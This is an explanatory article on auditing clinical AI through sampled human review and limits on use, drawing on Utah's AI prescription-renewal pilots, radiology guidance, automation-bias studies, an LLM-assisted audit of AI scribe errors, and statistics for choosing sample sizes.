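# Sampled Human Review of Clinical AI and Limits on Where It Is Used

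## What is sampled review, and why is it paired with limits on use?

In sampled review, clinicians check a selected portion of an AI system's outputs in a structured way, usually after those outputs have taken effect. For example, a hospital's radiologists might review 100 of the 2,000 scans that a system has processed each month. The purpose is to find out how often the system makes mistakes, and on what kinds of cases. Limits on use restrict a system to particular patients, settings and tasks, preferably ones on which it has been tested. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of the system's task, patients, users and inputs. The approved use is what a particular hospital allows, and it may be narrower. A manufacturer may sell a tool for the head scans of all adults, while a hospital switches it on only in the emergency department at night.

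An AI suggestion is any output that a clinician or patient may act on. One kind is a risk score. For example, software might use a ward patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate a 12% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over the next six hours. Another kind is a scan flag, which marks an image as probably abnormal. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists for British imaging and cancer departments, uses the example of a flag for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A third kind is a draft note, which software writes from a recording of a consultation for the doctor to correct and file.

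A well-documented example of the fourth kind, the prescription renewal, is a chatbot that the company Doctronic has run in Utah since January 2026. It renews existing prescriptions under an agreement in which the state holds off enforcing some of its licensing laws. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes the process. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history, while the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If the system finds no problems, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to someone else.

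An error looks different in each of these. A flag on a scan is right or wrong. A note can contain one wrong sentence among thirty correct ones. A renewal is a judgement on which two careful doctors might differ. A reviewer can't tell whether a 12% risk of sepsis was wrong from one patient, who either develops sepsis or doesn't, so they have to look at many patients with similar scores, or at the alerts the hospital triggers above some threshold.

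### Three arrangements for human checking

A clinician can check each output before it takes effect, check every output afterwards, or check a sample afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, uses all three in successive phases of the Doctronic pilot. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the prescription renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases each quarter.

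Sign-off, used in the first phase, is the only one of the three arrangements that reliably gives a clinician the chance to stop a wrong output before it reaches the patient, though clinicians often miss the error. Each disagreement between clinician and system also provides data. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a letter to the state's doctors' licensing board, describes a further review of each case in which physician and system disagree, with a score for the risk involved. The drawback of sign-off is that approving every renewal takes physicians' time, which reduces the time the system was meant to save.

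Reviewing every output after it has been acted on can sometimes limit harm. How often it does depends on the delay and on how fast the harm develops. A physician who checks a prescription renewal the next morning can call the pharmacy before the patient has taken more than a tablet or two. If a triage system has missed a brain bleed, the next morning may be too late. The Utah Department of Commerce promised the board that review would come "soon after" a prescription goes out, but the agreement's own description of that phase gives no deadline.

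Sampled review does very little for the individual patient. Doctronic's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so under a monthly review a patient may finish a 30-day supply before any physician opens the record. For 90–95% of renewals, no physician opens the record as part of that review. The sample can inform later decisions about whether to keep the system running, correct it, narrow its use or go back to sign-off. Reviewers who find a mistake can still call that patient, but patients outside the sample with the same mistake won't get a call unless the finding prompts someone to look for them.

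Utah has since repeated the sequence. Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne in October 2026. Under the plan reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), prescriptions for the first 100 patients are reviewed before they are issued, and those for the next 400 are reviewed weekly afterwards. After that, at least 10% are checked each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same move from prior to retroactive review in a second refill service. These are mostly plans so far, and in July 2026 KSL still described Doctronic as in its initial phase, with doctors reviewing every order.

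### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People use these three words loosely, and the Royal College of Radiologists separates them. Evaluation is the assessment of a system before or at the point of deployment, to confirm that it performs as expected. Auditing is structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard. Monitoring is continuous or routine observation of operational and safety indicators, to detect change over time. (The College also uses "post-deployment monitoring" as the name for the whole activity, audits included, so context has to settle which sense a reader is looking at.)

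Under this division, sampled review is a form of audit. Evaluation and monitoring differ from it mainly in what they can establish. An evaluation may include a period in shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but clinicians cannot see its outputs. This shows how the system performs before anyone relies on it, but the results become outdated. Monitoring is practical to run every day because it can use proxies, such as the share of scans that the system flags. If that share rises from 5% to 9% in a month, something has changed. The cause might be the software, the scanner or the patients, and the new flags might all be correct. Someone has to examine cases to find out what changed and whether the flags are correct.

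The College gives an example that combines these activities. Suppose the system and the radiologist disagree on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and on 8% two audits later. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it knows the cause. Few products come with a plan for this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator.

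### What reviewers measure

To judge whether an output is wrong, a reviewer needs a reference standard, which is the best available statement of the right answer. For imaging, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or a follow-up scan when neither is available.

Comparing the system's output with a reference standard places each case in one of four cells. The figures below are invented and describe a system that checks 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumothorax.

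| | Pneumothorax present | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly marks as negative, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct, here 45 of 140, or about 32%. Scans without a pneumothorax are so much more common than scans with one that about two in three flags are false alarms, even though the system is right on 90% of the scans in each group.

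The cases that reviewers open determine which of these measures a review can produce. The simpler of two audits in the College's guidance covers only the scans that the system flagged, which are in the top row of the table. It gives the positive predictive value but no information about the five missed cases. The fuller audit uses a text search to match the system's findings to the radiologists' reports, and experts then settle the discrepancies. This audit can estimate sensitivity, but it counts the system and the report as correct whenever they agree, so a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the software missed remains undetected among the 855.

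Renewals are even harder to check, since no laboratory test shows whether a renewal was appropriate. The Utah agreement calls for concordance between physician and system. This is an agreement rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewing clinician endorses. It equals the share of correct outputs only if the clinician is always right, and a clinician who has the system's answer on the screen may endorse decisions they would not have made alone.

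### Why each safeguard needs the other

Take sampling first. Dolin and colleagues write a model's performance at time *t* as

*M*ₜ = *g*(*f*, *p*ₜ),

where *f* is the model, *p*ₜ is the distribution of patients and data that it meets at that time, and *g* is the chosen measure, accuracy for example. The formula is simple, but it has *p* in it. An error rate belongs to a model together with a population, and it can move while the model stays exactly as it was. In the pneumothorax example, send the same system to a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition in place of 50. With sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, it produces 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops from 32% to about 8%.

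A limit on use keeps *p* roughly constant. For example, a tool for head scans might err on 4% of adults and 40% of children, in a hospital where children account for 2% of scans. The overall error rate would be about 4.7%. A sample of 200 scans would include about four children and turn up about nine errors, compared with eight in an all-adult sample, and that difference is too small for a reviewer to notice a problem. If the hospital then extended the tool to a children's ward, so that children accounted for 30% of scans, the overall rate would climb to nearly 15%, and the 4.7% measured last year would no longer be a useful guide. Dolin and colleagues point out that an average can hide a decline in a subgroup. If the hospital had excluded children from the start, its sample would have described the patients on whom it used the tool.

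Unlike sampled review, a limit on use applies in advance and to every patient. In the last phase of the Doctronic pilot, a set of restrictions, along with the pharmacist, is most patients' main protection against a bad renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on the pilot, rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to a treatment plan. The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list, 192 of them according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. It must also pass complex or doubtful cases to a physician, a step known as deferral. How well these restrictions protect patients depends on what they allow. The list in the signed agreement includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which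 an unreviewed mistake could do a patient far more harm.

A hospital that sets a careful limit on use probably still needs sampling. One reason is that the evidence behind the limit comes from an earlier time and often from more controlled conditions. The system can later get worse even on the patients for whom the hospital approved it. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a UK government programme that tries out ways of regulating AI medical devices, concludes that controlled testing alone does not represent real-world performance well enough and must be complemented by monitoring after release.

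The other reason is that practice can drift from a written limit without anyone deciding that it should. In *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists uses "scope creep" to mean uncontrolled expansion beyond validated or authorised uses. The College asks departments to keep AI strictly within its approved and intended use and, directly afterwards, calls monitoring essential for recognising when a system performs unexpectedly.

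A hypothetical case study in the College's March guidance shows how a limit on use can fail even when the software's specification is clear. An emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not meant for children, but adult and child scans share one list, and the staff do not know the tool's limits. When a child arrives with bleeding inside the skull, the tool does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality but does not mention it, assuming the tool will move the scan up the list, and the report comes several hours late. The department responds by keeping the tool for adults and automatically sending every child's head scan to the top.

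Sampling could have exposed that gap before the child arrived, but only if the reviewers drew their sample from all the head scans in the department. If the tool produces no output for children, a review of its outputs will never include a child. For each scan, the reviewers would have to check whether the tool should have handled it, whether it did, and what happened to the patient if it did not.

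The same questions help a hospital judge whether a limit is still in the right place. Errors that cluster in one drug or one age group are a reason to tighten it. A long run of deferred cases that physicians approve unchanged may be a reason to loosen it, but the hospital can find this pattern only if someone also reviews the deferred cases, as the Utah agreement requires each quarter. Utah has dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, though HealthDay reports this alongside the medical board's protest and does not attribute it to anything reviewers found in the cases. Loosening a limit brings in cases that the earlier sample did not cover. For example, a hospital that extends an adult tool to children has no measured error rate for children, however many adult scans its radiologists have reviewed.

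## How well do people recognise a wrong AI suggestion?

Sign-off can protect a patient from an AI error, and sampled review can count that error, only if the person checking notices it. In studies that deliberately showed clinicians wrong suggestions, many clinicians accepted them. Auditors have more time and no patient waiting, but the number of errors they report depends heavily on what they count as an error.

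### Clinicians at sign-off

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation of doctors using AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PCMedProject's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the error remained.

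Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a synopsis by Epocrates, a medical reference service. That is a detection rate of 25–35%, which could be too low or too high. The study is small, and a doctor who knows that no patient will read the reply may take less care than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave the physicians more reason to be suspicious than a system that errs once in 50 drafts would.

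In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

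| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images without a suggestion. Some of the images may have been harder, though that alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

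Clinicians have done better with electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity that software has interpreted for decades. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of cases in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians may have done better here because the evidence was in front of them. A clinician who can read a tracing can check the software's diagnosis in about a minute, whereas a doctor checking a drafted reply about a medicine may have to search the patient's record.

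The failure in these studies is commonly called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that supports clinical decisions. Aviation researchers quoted in *Black Box Warning* argued that automated cues also make people less likely to look for other evidence. People can also rely on the absence of an alert, as the radiographer does in the College's hypothetical case of the child's head scan.

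### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Suppose that 2% of a system's drafts are wrong and that a doctor catches 30% of the wrong ones, about the middle of the range in the message simulation. Of the 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, the doctor catches six and usually never learns about the other 14. The system's error rate therefore seems to the doctor to be 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate, and each missed error adds to the doctor's trust. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that delegates at a workshop held by the UK medicines and devices regulator described a "reliance bias" of this kind, in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

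A reviewer's doubts are also less often justified when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose a reviewer questions 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment, the reviewer raises 240 justified queries and 35 unjustified ones per 1,000 outputs. If 2% are wrong, the same reviewer raises 16 justified queries and 49 unjustified ones. About three in four of the reviewer's doubts are then mistaken, for the same reason that most of the pneumothorax flags in the earlier example were false alarms. A busy doctor will probably start to question fewer outputs as a result.

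Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well clinicians check a good system. A more accurate system can still be safer, even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong and clinicians catch 60% of those, 4% of all outputs reach patients with an error. If 2% are wrong and they catch 30%, only 1.4% do. Patients are better off with the second system, but sign-off contributes much less to their safety, because it catches errors in 0.6% of outputs instead of 6%.

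Most of this evidence concerns discrete recommendations, such as a category or a diagnosis. A draft note is longer, and the doctor has to compare it with a conversation that is already over. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, says that how automation bias carries over to notes is an open empirical question. None of the studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* covers tested whether fluent, confident text makes the bias worse. Biro, Handley and colleagues, in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found 127 errors in 31 of 44 draft notes from two AI scribes (note-writing software). Omissions were the most common kind, and Biro and colleagues suggest that they may be the hardest to notice, because the clinician has to remember what the note should have contained.

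### An audit of three AI scribes

An auditor can check a note against a transcript instead of relying on memory. In August 2026 Fox and colleagues, who work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, published what they call a census of the errors of three commercial scribes (A, B and C). They ran the same 142 consultations through all three. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio and wrote one note per consultation. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two, in different formats. The team collected 565 notes in total, having failed to capture notes from two of the products for one consultation.

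Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, 11 times for one particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each candidate with the full note and transcript and tried to refute it. If they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several findings can describe the same mistake, and the team grouped the 618 into about 265 distinct errors.

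Of the findings, 33.5% were things the note got wrong, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were omissions and 7.4% were irrelevant or misplaced text. The rest didn't fit the scheme. The largest cluster, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

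Another 93 findings concerned invented identities. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a 32-year-old woman, and one whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In 53 findings, Scribe A left out the diagnosis the doctor stated. In 42 findings, Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. All three products sometimes recorded a planned test as already done.

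Some of these failures would be less common in a hospital. The products had no access to patient records, and a scribe connected to one would not need to guess a name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. The share also varied with the material, from 43.4% of notes on the British consultations to 13.5% of notes on the 10 scenarios that a team member wrote without knowing about the planted details. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of consultations, and also on how strict the two checking models were.

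### The same errors under a different instruction

The checking models had instructions to refute a candidate error if refuting it was at all defensible, and to refute it when in doubt. To measure how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues took 115 notes, about a fifth of the total, and had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors in them again. This time the model had a lenient instruction to keep a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

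| How the 1,295 candidates were reviewed | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidates that the model verified from 9.3% to 79.0%, and no candidate went from verified to unverified. A hospital that read the strict figures would conclude that somewhat more than a quarter of the notes had a problem, while one that read the lenient figures for the same notes would conclude that nearly all of them did.

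The instruction mattered least where reviewers could settle a question by checking the text. In the full census, the strict reviewers verified 32.2% of the candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement, because they could check whether the number was in the transcript. They verified only 5.2% of those involving text under the wrong heading. In the re-reviewed sample, the share of heading errors verified rose from 4.3% to 88.5% under the lenient instruction. A misplaced sentence is usually worth fixing but also easy to excuse, so whether it counts as an error depends almost entirely on the instruction.

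The rule probably also explains some of the disagreement between published audits. Omissions make up 54% to 86% of the errors in the studies that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, against 23.1% in the census. Their strict reviewers rejected most of the omissions the first model proposed, often because the missing fact seemed immaterial or appeared elsewhere in the note. If they had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class in the census as well.

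The census has other limits. The same model proposed the errors and acted as the stricter of the two checkers, and nobody knows how many errors it missed. The notes did not come from live care, where consultations are longer and messier. The census included no clinician-written notes on the same consultations, so the results don't show whether the scribes do worse than doctors. (In an evaluation by a different vendor, reviewers marked 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes as containing invented content.) The authors work for a company that stands to gain from interest in evaluation, though they have released their prompts and findings so others can rerun the method.

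The human checks were small. A physician on the team judged 21 of the 618 findings without knowing which items had passed the models' review, and upheld 20. An independent clinician upheld 12 out of 12. Mixed in with these were 13 candidates that the models had rated important but then rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors, so their standard on those items was closer to the lenient one. Overall, they endorsed 45 of the 46 items they saw. The team points out that nearly all the items may have been real errors, or that clinicians asked to check a flag may tend to accept it, in which case the audit has the same weakness as sign-off.

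In *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a preprint posted the same month, Bergman and colleagues evaluated their company's own AI scribe on 385 paired consultations across five countries. Fox and colleagues report that, in this evaluation, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

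The two totals in the Bergman preprint can't show how much of the gap comes from missed errors and how much from a different idea of what an error is. The clinicians may well have missed many errors, since the physicians in the message simulation did, but not necessarily three quarters of them. The automated reviewer may also have flagged things that a clinician would notice and reasonably let pass, such as an inference that the conversation supports without stating it. In another vendor's study, counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

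Bergman's team treats the two figures as a range and doesn't claim that either is the true rate. That seems sensible, but the true rate could still fall outside the range, because an automated reviewer can overlook whole classes of error. Asking more clinicians might not establish the true rate either. In a separate study by members of the same team, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

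### Written scales, hidden answers and second reviewers

If reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, an obvious remedy is to write the standard down. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a written severity scale in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census. An error is critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. Without the scale, two language models grading the importance of the same details reached a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With the scale, two models reached 0.66. The gain is large, but the comparison is imperfect because the models and most of the details differed between the two runs.

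Clinicians also came close to the scale's grades. Across 32 findings, two clinicians gave the same grade in 25 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. The scale has only three grades, however, so a difference of one can separate an error that changes treatment from one that doesn't. Still, this result compares well with general ratings of quality. When reviewers rated 220 emergency department notes twice on an established nine-item scale, the correlation between the ratings was 0.07, so a note's score depended almost entirely on who rated it.

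Reviewers use a severity scale to rate how bad an error is, but they first need rules for deciding whether something is an error. For example, a doctor's note might mention an allergy in the history but not in the allergy section, and reviewers need a rule for whether that is an omission. Fox and colleagues examined 40 proposed omissions that their models had rejected, 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Published schemes differ on whether this counts as an omission. A hospital can choose either rule, but if it switches between two audits, its measured error rate will change even if the scribe has not.

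Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. A radiologist auditing scans would grade each image before seeing the system's flag. A physician auditing renewals would read the record and decide whether to renew the drug before seeing what the system did. The concordance rate in Utah's agreement would be more informative if physicians worked in this order. The case for hiding the answer rests mainly on experiments like the mammogram study, in which wrong suggestions swayed readers. These experiments give a strong reason to expect hiding to work, because a suggestion can't sway a reader who hasn't seen it. But they didn't test hiding itself, and the mammogram study did not include readers who saw no suggestion.

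Hiding the answer also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task from the beginning. This is practical for a sample, but doing it at every sign-off would defeat the purpose of the system. The method needs some adaptation for draft notes, because the note is itself under review. A reviewer could first listen to the recording or read the transcript, write down the facts the note should contain, and then open the note. Somebody else's verdict can always be hidden from the reviewer. In the census, the clinicians did not know which items the models had upheld or refused. If they had known, they might have been slower to call the refused items genuine, and it would have been harder to see how strict the models' standard was.

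In double review with adjudication, two people judge each case separately and a third settles any disagreement. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 51%. If they tend to miss the same errors, because both are tired or both trust the system, the second reviewer adds much less. Counting anything that either reviewer flags finds more errors than counting only what both flag, but it also produces more false alarms.

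The evidence from the census is a little discouraging, although it concerns language models rather than people. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to the stricter model raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 10.3%, a difference that could be chance. The extra review added 38 candidates and removed 25, so it may have corrected some mistakes. But both models were following the same strict instruction, and a second opinion can't correct a standard that both reviewers share. A hospital with a limited budget should probably write its rules before paying for a second reviewer. It could keep double review for the cases where mistakes matter most, and use the disagreements to find unclear rules.

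### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

None of these remedies measures how many errors a hospital's own reviewers miss. The hospital can measure this by mixing cases with known errors into the review and counting how many the reviewers find, as the message simulation did. If a department plants 40 errors in a year's audits and its reviewers find 24, their sensitivity is about 60% for errors of that kind, and the department can correct its observed error rate accordingly. It also needs cases known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Where the reviewers' job is to confirm flags from a machine, some of the flags should be deliberately false. The 13 refused candidates in the census could not serve this purpose, because nobody had established that they were false.

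Realistic errors are hard to plant, especially omissions. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tried to remove a single fact completely from a note while keeping the text natural. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Often the fact remained elsewhere in the note, since about a third of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place. If a hospital deletes one sentence and assumes the fact is gone, it may mark reviewers down for correctly finding it elsewhere.

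Reviewers who know that some cases contain planted errors may look more carefully during the test. If the planted errors are much more frequent or more obvious than real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high. For an after-the-fact audit, a hospital can keep planted cases rare and insert copies that no one will use for treatment. It has to be more careful when planting errors at sign-off, because an error that the clinician misses could reach a patient. A simulation avoids that danger but introduces the artificial conditions that make Biro's figures hard to interpret.

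### Language models as first-pass reviewers

A language model can read every note, which no hospital could pay clinicians to do. It could check each note against the transcript and pass suspicious ones to a person. This works fairly well for statements that appear in the note. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

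Language models were worse at detecting missing information than added or altered content. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one error. The copy lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. They then tested eight designs of language-model reviewer and counted how often each gave the flawed copy the lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The reviewers did so in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. A real auditor doesn't have a clean copy for comparison, and when the models saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones.

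According to the authors, an added sentence gives the model something to check against the transcript, whereas a missing one leaves no text to check. Rewording the request or taking votes among several answers did not produce useful detection. It did help to have the model first list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note, which turns the vague question of whether anything is missing into a series of specific ones. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. Another, which did everything in a single request, found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither could find an omission when the same fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

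If 150 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, close to the 15.4% of notes in the census with a verified omission, the single-request version would flag about 55 of them and miss 95 at the benchmark rates. It would also flag about 53 of the other 850 notes, so roughly half its flags would be wrong. A hospital could not rely on even these figures, because the benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to notes from real products. The team had to reset the thresholds for those notes, and a hospital would have to reset them for its own.

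People don't seem to share the model's particular weakness at finding omissions, though they may not be good at it either. In the message simulation, Fox and colleagues found that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The comparison is based on four flawed drafts, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. Still, the result suggests that a person and a model would miss somewhat different things, which makes them more useful together than two reviewers who fail on the same cases.

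The benefit disappears if people read only what the model flags. In the example above, no clinician would open the 95 notes with omissions that the model failed to flag, and the hospital would have no sign of those omissions. So reviewers also need a random selection of unflagged notes, which they should read against the transcript without knowing whether the model flagged them.

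## How should the sample be drawn, and how many outputs must be reviewed?

A random sample can reveal only the errors it includes. Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 outputs a week, 0.5% of them seriously wrong, and clinicians review 100 chosen at random. The system makes 10 serious errors a week, but the 5% sample includes an average of one every two weeks. A 5% sample is not unusually small. Utah's agreement sets 5–10% for the last phase of the Doctronic pilot, while the Royal College of Radiologists gives no figure and leaves each department to choose a sample size in proportion to clinical risk and workload.

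### What 100 reviews can show

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is about 39% for *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 100. In about six weeks out of ten, the reviewers will see no serious error, although the system made 10. This also assumes that they recognise every error they open. If they notice only 70%, which would be good by the standards of the message simulation, the share of outputs with an error they would notice falls to 0.35%, and the chance of finding one falls to about 30%.

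The weekly figure is also very coarse. A sample of 100 can give an error rate of 0%, 1% or 2%, but not 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5% and the reviewers were perfect, about 61% of weeks would show 0%, 30% would show 1%, and 9% would show 2% or more. When a sample of 100 outputs contains one error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

A week without errors still sets an upper limit on the error rate. If *n* outputs are reviewed, the highest error rate *p* that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in drug safety, where a trial often ends without a single case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 100 clean reviews the limit is 3%, or 60 serious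 errors a week in the example. The paper also discusses how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects, and the formula can be adjusted for this. If reviewers notice 70% of errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.7 × 100), or about 4.3%.

The same equation gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| True error rate | Reviews needed if reviewers notice every error | Reviews needed if they notice 70% |
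|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

At 100 reviews a week, a hospital needs about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one output in 1,000, and more than 40 weeks with the less attentive reviewers. Measuring an error rate takes far more reviews than finding one example. To estimate a rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² reviews. Measuring a rate of 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes roughly 3,060 reviews, about five times as many as a 95% chance of finding one error at that rate requires.

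The number of outputs reviewed matters much more than the percentage. A clinic that reviews 5% of its 200 weekly outputs reads 10, and even if all 10 are correct, its error rate could be as high as 26%. A hospital group that reviews 5% of 20,000 outputs reads 1,000, and if all of those are correct, its error rate could be at most 0.3%. A rule that fixes only a percentage therefore protects the smallest sites least. Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and want methods with explicit guarantees on their error rates. A hospital could start by writing down the error rate it wants to detect and the probability of detecting it, then calculate the sample size from those.

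These formulas assume that every output has the same chance of selection. In practice, a computer should pick the cases at random from the system's full log for the week, before anyone has looked at them. Taking the first 100 outputs on Monday morning would leave out the night shift and the weekend. Reviewers also shouldn't replace a long or incomplete record with an easier one, because the difficult records may be the ones where the system fails. The formulas also assume that errors are independent. If 100 draft notes come from only four doctors, and the software can't process one doctor's accent, the sample contains less information than 100 unrelated notes would.

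### Sampling risky groups more heavily

Random sampling gives a fair estimate on average, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the estimate varies widely when errors are rare. Ideally, reviewers would open only the wrong outputs. A hospital can't identify these in advance, but it often has a reasonable guess about where errors concentrate, such as blood thinners among prescription renewals or poor recordings among draft notes.

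Suppose a tenth of the 2,000 outputs belong to a high-risk group, and 8 of those 200 are seriously wrong (4%), compared with 2 of the other 1,800 (about 0.11%). The overall rate is still 0.5%. If the hospital now draws a stratified sample, with 50 outputs from each group, the reviewers can expect about two errors a week instead of 0.5, and their chance of seeing at least one rises from 39% to 88%.

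Two errors in 100 would suggest a rate of 2%, four times the true one, because half the sample came from a group that makes up a tenth of the outputs. To correct this, the hospital weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all outputs:

overall rate = (0.1 × rate in high-risk group) + (0.9 × rate in the rest).

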